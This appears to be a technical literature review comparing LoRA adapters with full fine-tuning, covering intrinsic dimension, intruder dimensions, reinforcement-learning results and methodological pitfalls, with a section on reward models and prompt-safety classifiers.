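The low figures for language models led Hu and colleagues to hypothesize that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank update, which is the idea behind LoRA. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) makes a similar argument, that low-rank matrices span the small subspace in which fine-tuning operates. Hollinsworth and colleagues cited the success of fine-tuning with few free parameters as one reason to trust their rank-256 adapters.

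The inference is invalid because intrinsic dimension counts free numbers across the whole model, while rank describes the shape of the change to each matrix. When d = 1, the update is one trained number times a random direction in the space of all the weights. The part of that direction belonging to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is itself a random matrix, which has rank 4,096 with probability 1, so a single trained number changes every matrix in the model at full rank. If the random matrix's entries are normally distributed, its stable rank is about 1,024, and a rank-16 adapter could reproduce at most about 1.6% of it.

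Araya and colleagues prove that rearranging the weights leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, because the distribution of a random subspace doesn't depend on the order of the weights. But rearranging the entries of a matrix can greatly change its rank. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero entries are 4,096 equal values has rank 1 if they fill a single row and rank 4,096 if they lie along the diagonal.

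An adapter can also fail on a task whose intrinsic dimension is lower than the adapter's number of parameters. One example is the toy reward model that scores a response by the smaller of its helpfulness h and safety s. With one adapted layer, the score is exactly right only if the layer copies h into one of the two empty places and s into the other. That fixes four of the layer's 16 weights and leaves 12 free. The intrinsic dimension of an exact solution is therefore 4, and a random four-dimensional subspace contains one with probability 1. A rank-1 adapter on this layer has eight parameters but can't express a solution.

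In real models too, having more parameters than the intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that an adapter can solve the task. Rank-1 adapters on only the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-Large have about 98,000 parameters, 475 times the intrinsic dimension of MRPC, but this alone doesn't show that any setting of them works. A low intrinsic dimension still makes LoRA's success less surprising. If solutions are so plentiful that a small random subspace contains one, a much larger set of low-rank updates will often contain one too. Only a test with low-rank updates can establish whether it does for a given task.

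Full fine-tuning usually produces updates of high rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. In an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model trained with Direct Preference Optimization, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same to within a small tolerance, yet the update matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. The averages for three other models, one also trained on preferences, were 99.2% to 99.5%. Sparse updates can have high rank because, as with the diagonal matrix, a few changed entries per row are enough.

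Rank counts even the weakest directions in an update, so these percentages probably overstate how much an adapter would miss. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used a measure that gives stronger directions more weight. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates were spread over the equivalent of about 385 and 345 directions, respectively. If 345 directions were equally strong, a rank-16 adapter could copy less than 5% of the update and a rank-256 adapter 74%. Biderman and colleagues (2024) likewise found that full fine-tuning produced updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters.

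LoRA can still match the task performance of full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar did so with adapters whose updates had far fewer directions. Training the adapters produced a different solution, however, and its performance on the task does not establish how it behaves outside the task.

### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues wanted adapters much smaller than LoRA allows even at rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the update out of the frozen matrix W itself. It takes the two strongest pieces of W, with output directions U, strengths Σ and input directions V, and sets

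W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

where R is a 2 by 2 matrix that remixes those pieces. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains R directly. TinyLoRA instead writes R as a sum of fixed random matrices,

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

and trains only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Matrices in different parts of the model can share the same numbers, so the whole adapter can have as few parameters as one wants, down to a single one.

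This construction limits rank as well as the number of free parameters, unlike a random subspace of all the weights. Each matrix's update has rank at most 2, so when TinyLoRA succeeds, that is direct evidence that rank 2 can be enough. Rank and the number of free parameters can also vary separately. Keeping two pieces of W worked somewhat better than keeping one, but keeping more made the results worse, which Morris and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation.

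Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it did best with a million or more. These results led to the estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does.

The gain on GSM8K may overstate how much the model learned, because another set of results in the same work lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from an earlier paper with a different set-up. Part of the 15-point gain may come from something simple, such as the format of the answers. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters gave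 about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87%.

Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, in which case it would have had less to learn from fine-tuning. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their best performance. All the tests were on mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that much of the change could be in style, such as writing longer solutions.

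They think the gap between the two kinds of training exists because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new responses. Features of a response that are unrelated to the reward average out over many draws, while features that affect it add up. In supervised training, the model sees the same solutions repeatedly and has to imitate every word, including the irrelevant ones. In reward-model training, a preference label carries as little information as a right-or-wrong reward, but the comparisons usually come from a fixed dataset, so accidental differences between the two responses don't average out in the same way. We therefore can't infer from these results how small an adapter on a reward model could be.

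An ordinary adapter can also reproduce the test results of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices learned to imitate such a model from only 100 problems. For all four pairs of models, the adapted model matched the accuracy of the one it imitated on GSM8K and a harder maths test. The paper concludes that the adapter captures the entire change in the model's output distribution. Equal accuracy on two maths tests is too little evidence for that, since two models can solve the same problems and still respond differently to other prompts.

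### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the weights differently even when the models were equally accurate. They compared the directions of each matrix's pieces before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten strongest pieces pointed almost the same way as some piece of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest pieces were close to perpendicular to every original direction. They call these intruder dimensions, defined as directions whose cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

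In LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, intruder dimensions appeared with adapters up to at least rank 256. A maths adapter of rank 2,048 had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa-Base models trained on six classification tasks, LoRA at ranks up to 16 also produced intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning did not, although both methods were equally accurate on those tasks.

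Shuttleworth and colleagues linked intruders to forgetting, which they measured by how much worse a model became at predicting text like its pre-training data, or at unrelated tasks. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it forgot more. Among RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at different learning rates, the number of intruders correlated almost perfectly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but not significantly with test accuracy.

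One way to test whether the intruders cause the forgetting is to weaken the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths problems with a rank-256 adapter, reducing those intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore caused a good part of the forgetting and contributed little to the task.

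When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next, intruder dimensions accumulated. The LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, and those with the lowest ranks forgot the most. A developer who adds a safety adapter to a model and then fine-tunes it again with LoRA follows much the same procedure, although this experiment tested classification, not refusals.

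Rank alone doesn't determine whether intruders appear. Xie and Alanwar used each matrix's original singular values to calculate how strong an update must be to create one. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices they scanned. Giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold did as well, but that requires measuring the thresholds first. Under one standard recipe at rank 256, 0% of matrices in OLMo-2-7B had intruders, compared with 91% in Mistral-7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral cut the share of matrices past the threshold to 27% and reduced forgetting by about three quarters, with no loss of performance on the maths task.

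Xie and Alanwar also strengthened the Mistral adapter in selected matrices. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they chose matrices that their calculation put past the threshold, but only to 39 when they made the same total amount of change in the other matrices. A count of intruders can still mislead. *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer with only a moderate number of them can have much of its update in those directions.

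In full fine-tuning, the update was spread over hundreds of directions, so its strongest new component was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. Strong updates can also avoid creating intruders if they stay close to the original directions. A TinyLoRA update that remixes the two strongest components of W can only rotate them within the plane they span, so each new direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 to one of the originals, above the usual intruder threshold of 0.5. An adapter with 13 parameters can therefore change the structure of the weights less than a LoRA adapter with millions.

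### Reward models and preference tasks

No published work appears to have measured the intrinsic dimension of a language-model reward model, or of any task of predicting human preferences between responses. The closest result is in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which trains small reward networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, in a 200-dimensional subspace. But the researchers chose 200 as a setting rather than finding it as a threshold by raising d. By default, they also derive the subspace from an initial training run on preference data rather than choosing it at random.

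Measuring the dimension requires a careful choice of threshold. The InstructGPT reward models have an accuracy of 72.4%, so the usual threshold of 90% of that accuracy would be 65.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so a model at that threshold would have only 68% of the improvement over guessing. A threshold of 90% of the improvement would be 70.2%, and the dimension needed to reach it could be much higher.

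If a reward model reached 70.2% in a random subspace of, say, 1,000 dimensions, that would prove that 1,000 numbers are enough for that score on that benchmark. Finding out whether rank 16 is enough would require training a rank-16 adapter.

Reaching the score also wouldn't show how the reward model behaves on other inputs. Shuttleworth and colleagues got equal accuracy from LoRA runs that differed only in the scaling constant α, but one setting produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than the other. Reward models with equal pairwise accuracy could similarly differ on the unusual responses a policy learns to write.

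## Controlled comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning

Training the same model on the same data with and without an adapter is the most direct way to measure how much a rank limit reduces performance. Researchers have done this mainly for programming, mathematics and general instruction following. Their results give a baseline for the safety experiments, because a LoRA set-up that already does worse on ordinary tasks may do poorly on a safety task for reasons unrelated to safety.

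### Code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics in two ways. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. In instruction fine-tuning, it learned to imitate answers to questions, using 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the maths models on GSM8K. The percentages of correct answers, after 20 billion tokens of raw text or four passes through the instruction data, were:

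| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, raw text | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Code, instructions | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Maths, instructions | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

On raw text, no adapter matched full fine-tuning, and the gap widened with more data. Full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on code after 4 billion tokens, and the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion to reach about the same score. On code instructions, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning's best score, which was 49.7% after eight passes through the data. Lower ranks scored well below full fine-tuning on code, but rank 64 came close to it on mathematics.

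Some of the gap on raw text may come from the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues tested a range of rates for each method and found that the best rate for instruction fine-tuning was about ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. But in the final raw-text runs, they used the same rate for both methods on code, and a rate only four times as high for LoRA on mathematics.

LoRA usually preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues measured this by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code instructions, the rank-256 adapter at four passes and full fine-tuning at eight were equally good at programming, but the adapted model averaged 63.1% on the three tests and the fully fine-tuned model 44.6%. After training on mathematics, the rank-256 adapter lost nearly as much as full fine-tuning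 did.

Safety training resembles general chat training more than either of these subjects. Biderman and colleagues also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 conversations, maths problems and other examples. GPT-4 graded the models on 80 short conversations, and every adapter, even at rank 16, came within one standard error of full fine-tuning. With only 80 conversations, the test could have missed a modest difference. On GSM8K, the best rank-16 model scored 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning and 33.5% for rank 256. Full fine-tuning performed best after two passes through the data, while LoRA needed four.

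"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" tested whether a low-rank update could approximate full fine-tuning by computing the singular values of the full updates from the raw-text code runs. In one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, it took more than 1,500 singular components to account for 90% of the update. The number grew during training and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices. The paper notes that this shows only that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find a low-rank solution, and one may still exist. Adding a little random noise to a matrix also gives a similar spectrum, so many of the components may do nothing useful.

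### The *LoRA Without Regret* experiments

Thinking Machines Lab varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and swept the learning rate separately for every condition. The supervised runs trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, or on part of OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of worked reasoning. For these runs, the lab compared loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference answers, and did not score answers the models generated.

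With high ranks, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. With lower ranks, it followed this curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown generally began sooner the lower the rank. The lab attributes the slowdown to the data containing more information than the adapter can store, and estimates that most post-training datasets are small enough to avoid this. In the runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the lab thinks may be random variation.

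The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, for which the lab has no adequate theoretical explanation. The best rate hardly depended on the rank, changing by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The form of the update partly explains this. The update (α/r)BA is α times the average of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each of them by the same expected amount. The expected value of their average therefore doesn't depend on r, and early training looks the same at any rank.

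On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples the optimiser averages over before each step) increased. Raising the rank did not close the gap, which probably arises because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so researchers can avoid most of the gap by keeping batches small.

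Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers. The number of parameters doesn't explain this, because on Llama-3.1-8B feed-forward adapters of rank 128 did better than attention-only adapters of rank 256, and both have about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further gain. The lab suggests that the early effect of training comes mostly through the layers with the most parameters, so an adapter has to cover those layers to learn as full fine-tuning does. Many older studies followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention matrices, and may have made LoRA look worse than it is.

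In reinforcement learning on maths problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, rewarding correct answers. Every rank reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise, and LoRA worked over a wider range of learning rates. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different sizes trained almost identically to full fine-tuning and scored similarly on new competition problems. These results fit the lab's estimate that the rewards carry little information. In both experiments, the lab applied the adapter to the policy and checked answers directly, without a learned reward model.

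### Replications

Two small replications agree on the main points. In *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, mlsquare trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 instruction examples. Full fine-tuning and rank-256 adapters on all layers tied with a loss of 1.8457. Rank 1 gave 1.8489, and rank-256 adapters on attention layers only did worst, at 1.8548. The best learning rates for rank 256 and full fine-tuning again differed by a factor of ten. The held-out set had only 100 examples, so the order of the closest results means little. In reinforcement learning, mlsquare matched full fine-tuning with rank 1 over 50 steps, and Hugging Face did the same over 500 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face compared the reward during training, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems.

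A much larger test found that LoRA did slightly but consistently worse than full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four commercial datasets, with 5,000 examples each and rank-64 adapters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and the gap shrank as models grew. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 and made little difference after that.

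O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, rather than ten times. Their runs were short, and Thinking Machines Lab had already observed that the best ratio is higher in short runs (about 15), because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter needs time to have much effect. Ten times the full fine-tuning rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for a learning-rate sweep, but using it without a sweep risks training at a poor rate.

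Models with nearly equal loss can also differ in which requests they refuse, because loss is an average over all the tokens in the reference answers, and a few tokens can decide whether a model refuses. O'Neill and colleagues used AI judges to evaluate the answers their models generated. Lower loss usually went with better answers among runs that used the same model, dataset and training method, but it did not reliably predict answer quality across model families.

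Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found a large difference in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning that did not show up in the loss. They trained models to follow procedures with many branches, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. On the booking task, a rank-32 adapter reached a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89), but an AI judge scored it 2.54 out of 5 for completing the task correctly, against 4.11 for full fine-tuning. On insurance claims, the most complex procedure, a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10 and full fine-tuning scored 4.47.

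They conclude that such procedures need a high-rank update, but the results don't fit this explanation well. If rank were the limit, raising it should help, but on the booking task the score fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128. They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and argue that a different learning rate would not have helped because the loss had already reached its minimum and begun to rise. But by their own evidence, loss is a bad guide to performance on this task. Their experiment is better evidence that two methods can behave differently even when we wouldn't expect it from their losses.

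### Disagreements about reinforcement learning

The finding that rank 1 is enough has held up less well outside the original tasks. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort names, and rank 1 did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. When the model had to reorder shuffled sentences, ranks 1 and 4 learned clearly more slowly than ranks 16 and 64. The low-rank rewards were still rising after 100 steps, so those adapters may only have needed more time. The gaps between ranks were wider on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which compares more than 12 adapter methods on reasoning tasks, concludes that rank-1 adapters severely limit what a model can learn.

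High-rank adapters can also make a model worse. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a single GPU for at most 24 hours each, with adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. Rank 8 changed the models little. With rank 256, DeepScaleR, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised for mathematics, got sharply worse on validation problems at rank 256, and Qwen3-0.6B came close to collapse.

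Khan and colleagues suggest that short, noisy training disrupts models that are already well tuned for a task. Full fine-tuning would not fit in the GPU's memory, so they could not check whether it would have had the same effect. Two other models improved in validation, yet their final scores were within 0.1 points of the untrained models' scores on all nine competition measures. That is closer than chance variation would normally allow, so those scores may not reflect the trained adapters.

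*Structure Over Scale* (2026) also reports that high-rank LoRA collapsed in reinforcement learning, this time on Qwen3-8B. DoRA, a variant that trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, fell less sharply, from 84.0% at rank 16 to 75.0% at rank 64. Each DoRA score comes from one random seed.

An adapter can also hide differences between rewards. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares three ways of having AI judges score a policy's responses. With full fine-tuning, the policies trained with these methods scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 in the final evaluation. With rank-32 adapters, all three scored 0.295. The paper attributes this to the adapters' limited capacity, though the results would look the same if training had changed the policy too little for any other reason. A safety researcher who tested these rewards only with LoRA would have concluded that the choice between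 them didn't matter.

### Why published comparisons conflict

Many studies never tune the learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants reported results at a single fixed rate. When they properly tuned nine of these variants and ordinary LoRA, the best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other. The learning rate can determine whether LoRA seems to work at all. In one set of tests in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the average score rose from 54 at a rate of 0.000001 to 91 at 0.0005. The learning rate also determined the result of the comparison of prompt-safety classifiers in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. Batch size can distort comparisons in the same way, and in *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) consider it an overlooked reason why studies of LoRA variants disagree on the same benchmarks.

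The scaling factor makes comparisons between ranks especially hard to interpret. With α fixed at 32, the standard formula multiplies BA by 4 at rank 8 and by 1/8 at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 and could not improve on it, but Biderman and colleagues found that rank 256 worked much better with α = 512 than with α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. An experiment that keeps α at 32 could therefore miss a benefit of higher rank that a larger α would reveal.

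*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) works out how the best learning rate changes with the rank r in a simplified model of training. If the update is (α/r)BA, with A random and B zero at the start, the best rate stays the same as r grows. Without the division by r, the best rate falls in proportion to 1/√r. Khan and colleagues write W + BA, without a scaling factor. If they trained in that form and used the same learning rate for every rank, a rate suited to rank 8 would be more than five times too high at rank 256, which could explain the collapses.

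Random variation is another problem, particularly with small datasets. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-Base on 12 language tasks with 10 or 20 random seeds per task. On some of the smaller tasks, the best and worst seeds differed by more than 30 points for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a comparison using one seed could have favored either method.

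Running so many seeds revealed that the result depended on the amount of data. On tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, where full fine-tuning tended to overfit, LoRA averaged 70.6 against 62.7 for full fine-tuning. LoRA averaged 77.9 against 79.8 on tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and 90.6 against 91.3 on larger ones. LoRA's average over all 12 tasks was higher, which hides its deficit on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Preference datasets for reward models usually have well over 10,000 comparisons.

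Some of the studies that Chen, Liu and colleagues examined also used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the final score. This favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, because it selects scores that are high partly by chance. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. LoRA was 4.2 points behind full fine-tuning when they chose the stopping point on one half of the held-out data and tested on the other half, but only 1.9 points behind when they used one half for both.

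### A checklist for the safety experiments

A difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on a safety task is good evidence about the rank limit only if the experiment meets most of these conditions:

- The researchers swept the learning rate separately for each method, and the best rates were not at the edge of the range.
- The adapters covered the feed-forward layers as well as attention.
- Any comparison between ranks retuned the learning rate or accounted for the scaling factor.
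- The batch size was small, or the researchers tuned it for each method.
- The difference was larger than the spread between several random seeds.
- The researchers chose settings and stopping points on different data from the test data.
- They measured the behaviour in question, such as harmful compliance, and not just the loss.

A finding of no difference needs the same checks, plus a test sensitive enough to detect a gap that would matter in practice.

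## Experiments on reward models and safety classifiers

Reward models and safety classifiers are easier to test than chat models because researchers can check their outputs directly against human judgements. A fair test of LoRA also needs a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, but some of the best-known experiments don't include one.

### Reward models on familiar data

Sidahmed and colleagues, at Google, ran the main early comparison of reward models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model, called XXS, XS and S from smallest to largest. The reward models judged four things: whether replies to adversarial prompts were harmless, how helpful answers were, the quality of summaries of Reddit posts, and actions for controlling an Android phone. The adapters covered only the attention matrices. Accuracy on held-out data from the same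 sources, in percent, was:

| Model | Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Full | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| S | Rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 |
| S | Rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 |
| S | Rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| S | Rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |
| XS | Full | 77.0 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 88.6 |
| XS | Rank 8 | 76.8 | 82.6 | – | 89.2 |
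| XS | Rank 4 | – | 81.8 | 76.8 | 89.7 |
| XXS | Full | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| XXS | Rank 8 | 72.5 | 79.3 | – | 87.1 |
| XXS | Rank 4 | – | 77.8 | 73.2 | 85.8 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. For the three text tasks, their main comparison uses the scores from rank 4, the rank at which LoRA did best on average. On model S, LoRA at ranks 1 and 16 scored 0.6 to 2.3 points below full fine-tuning on all four tasks.

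These gaps are weak evidence of a limit on representation. A rank-16 adapter can express every update that a rank-8 adapter can, yet it scored 4.1 points lower on harmlessness, so the difference must come from training or chance. The table gives one figure for each setting and no spread across random seeds, and chance alone could account for differences of a point or two. Only phone control on model S shows the pattern expected from a rank limit, with accuracy rising at every step from rank 1 to full fine-tuning. But on the two smaller models, the adapters did better than full fine-tuning at the same task.

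On the smallest model, LoRA scored 0.9 to 2.4 points below full fine-tuning on all three text tasks. Sidahmed and colleagues say that LoRA catches up as models grow. It did on harmlessness and summaries, but on helpfulness the rank-8 adapter was further behind on S (1.6 points) than on XXS (0.9 points). The researchers also trained Gemini Pro reward models for answering questions about images, and adapters of every rank from 1 to 32 scored 0.6 to 1.2 points below full fine-tuning.

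Even at rank 1, reward models came within about two points of full fine-tuning, as expected if preference labels carry little information. Adapters on the feed-forward layers might have closed some of the remaining gap, since Thinking Machines Lab found attention-only adapters clearly worse. Every test set came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't measure how well the reward models would score unfamiliar responses.

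### How much an adapter adds to frozen features

Comparing an adapter with a frozen-backbone classifier shows how much of a reward model's accuracy depends on changing the language model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, made this comparison with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Using 400,000 preference comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection, their frozen classifier with a small nonlinear head reached 63.8% pairwise accuracy on held-out data from the same collection, and an ordinary trained reward model reached 72.1%.

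Yang and colleagues call this second model just "the baseline" in their main results, so readers could easily mistake it for a fully fine-tuned one. The appendix lists rank-32 adapters for all the main experiments, which used Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained all the weights only in a separate run with Llama 3 8B, on a different dataset. The main experiments therefore compare frozen features with LoRA, and can't show whether LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning.

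More data hardly helped the frozen classifier. Its accuracy was 62.2% with 8,000 comparisons, 63.9% with 40,000 and 63.8% with 400,000, while the baseline rose from 66.1% to 68.8% and then 72.1%. The plateau suggests a limit on representation, with the frozen features either lacking some of the information the judgements depend on or holding it in a form that a small head can't use. The adapter got past this limit by changing the features.

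How well frozen features work depends on the starting model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty. Two of its four methods train only heads on frozen features, one trains an ensemble of LoRA adapters with linear heads, and one derives rewards from a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. The two frozen-feature methods did worse than the others when they started from Qwen3, a general-purpose language model. They did much better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. That earlier training had already adapted the features to judging responses, so a new head was enough.

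*RewardUQ* ranks the methods by a score that combines accuracy with confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses don't overlap. Confident predictions raise the ranking score if they are correct and lower it if they are wrong. A method can therefore rank higher because its uncertainty estimates improve, even if it doesn't order more pairs correctly. *RewardUQ* also tests the LoRA ensembles only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and none of the four methods is an ordinary reward model with all its weights trained.

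### Prompt-safety classifiers and the learning rate

The prompt-safety study *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* is the most carefully controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on a safety task. The researchers used two models with 400 million parameters each, pre-trained on the same data. One is an encoder, in which every word in the prompt can draw on every other, and the other is a decoder, which processes text from left to right, as chat models do. They trained both on 29,095 human-labeled prompts and tested them on 1,709 others, after removing test prompts that also appeared in the training data.

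The adapters had rank 16 and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They had 8.1 million parameters, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning. Most results are averages over 15 random seeds. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts flagged and the share of safe prompts passed, so guessing scores 50%.

At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on the encoder. On the decoder, it beat LoRA by 2.8 points when a new classification head gave the label and by 2.7 points when the model wrote the word "safe" or "unsafe". On the encoder, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few failed runs don't explain the gap.

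Those learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The researchers later tried six rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data, and both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate. LoRA's best rate was therefore still the usual ten times that of full fine-tuning, but too high a rate lowered LoRA's score much more. At the original rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best and full fine-tuning 0.2 points below. At five times the original rates, LoRA fell to 68.0% and full fine-tuning only to 83.2%.

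The scaling factor may be part of the reason. The study divided α = 64 by √r instead of r, so it multiplied BA by 16 rather than the standard 4. With the kind of optimiser used here, this makes the first steps change the weights about four times as much at the same learning rate. A rate taken from experiments with the standard scaling could easily have been too high.

Tuning both learning rates made LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent on the encoder, but the researchers did not run a matched search on the decoder. Halving LoRA's learning rate there raised the accuracy of the one-word version by 1.7 points, to 80.4%, compared with 81.3% for full fine-tuning at its original rate. Poor tuning may therefore explain much of the decoder gap too. These results give no evidence of an accuracy that a rank-16 adapter cannot reach.

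### Unfamiliar inputs

In Kumar and colleagues' analysis in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, full fine-tuning does worse than frozen features on unfamiliar inputs. The new head starts with random weights, so its first outputs are wrong however good the features are, and training corrects the errors partly by changing the features. The features change only for inputs like the training data, and the head adapts to those changed features, which makes it less accurate on other inputs. Kumar and colleagues also found this effect in image recognition experiments.

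An adapter changes less than full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't necessarily distort less, as a single training step shows. Suppose the training input to a matrix W is x, and an unfamiliar input x' has the same length but is perpendicular to x. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g depends on the error. The output for x' stays the same, because xᵀx' = 0.

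With LoRA, the first step changes B by a multiple of g(Ax)ᵀ. The output for x' then changes in proportion to

(Ax)ᵀ(Ax')

This is usually not zero, because A maps thousands of input dimensions to only r numbers, which makes perpendicular inputs overlap. For a random A, the change for x' is typically about 1/√r as large as the change for x, or a quarter as large at rank 16. LoRA can therefore disturb features on inputs that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged, and only experiments can establish which method performs better.

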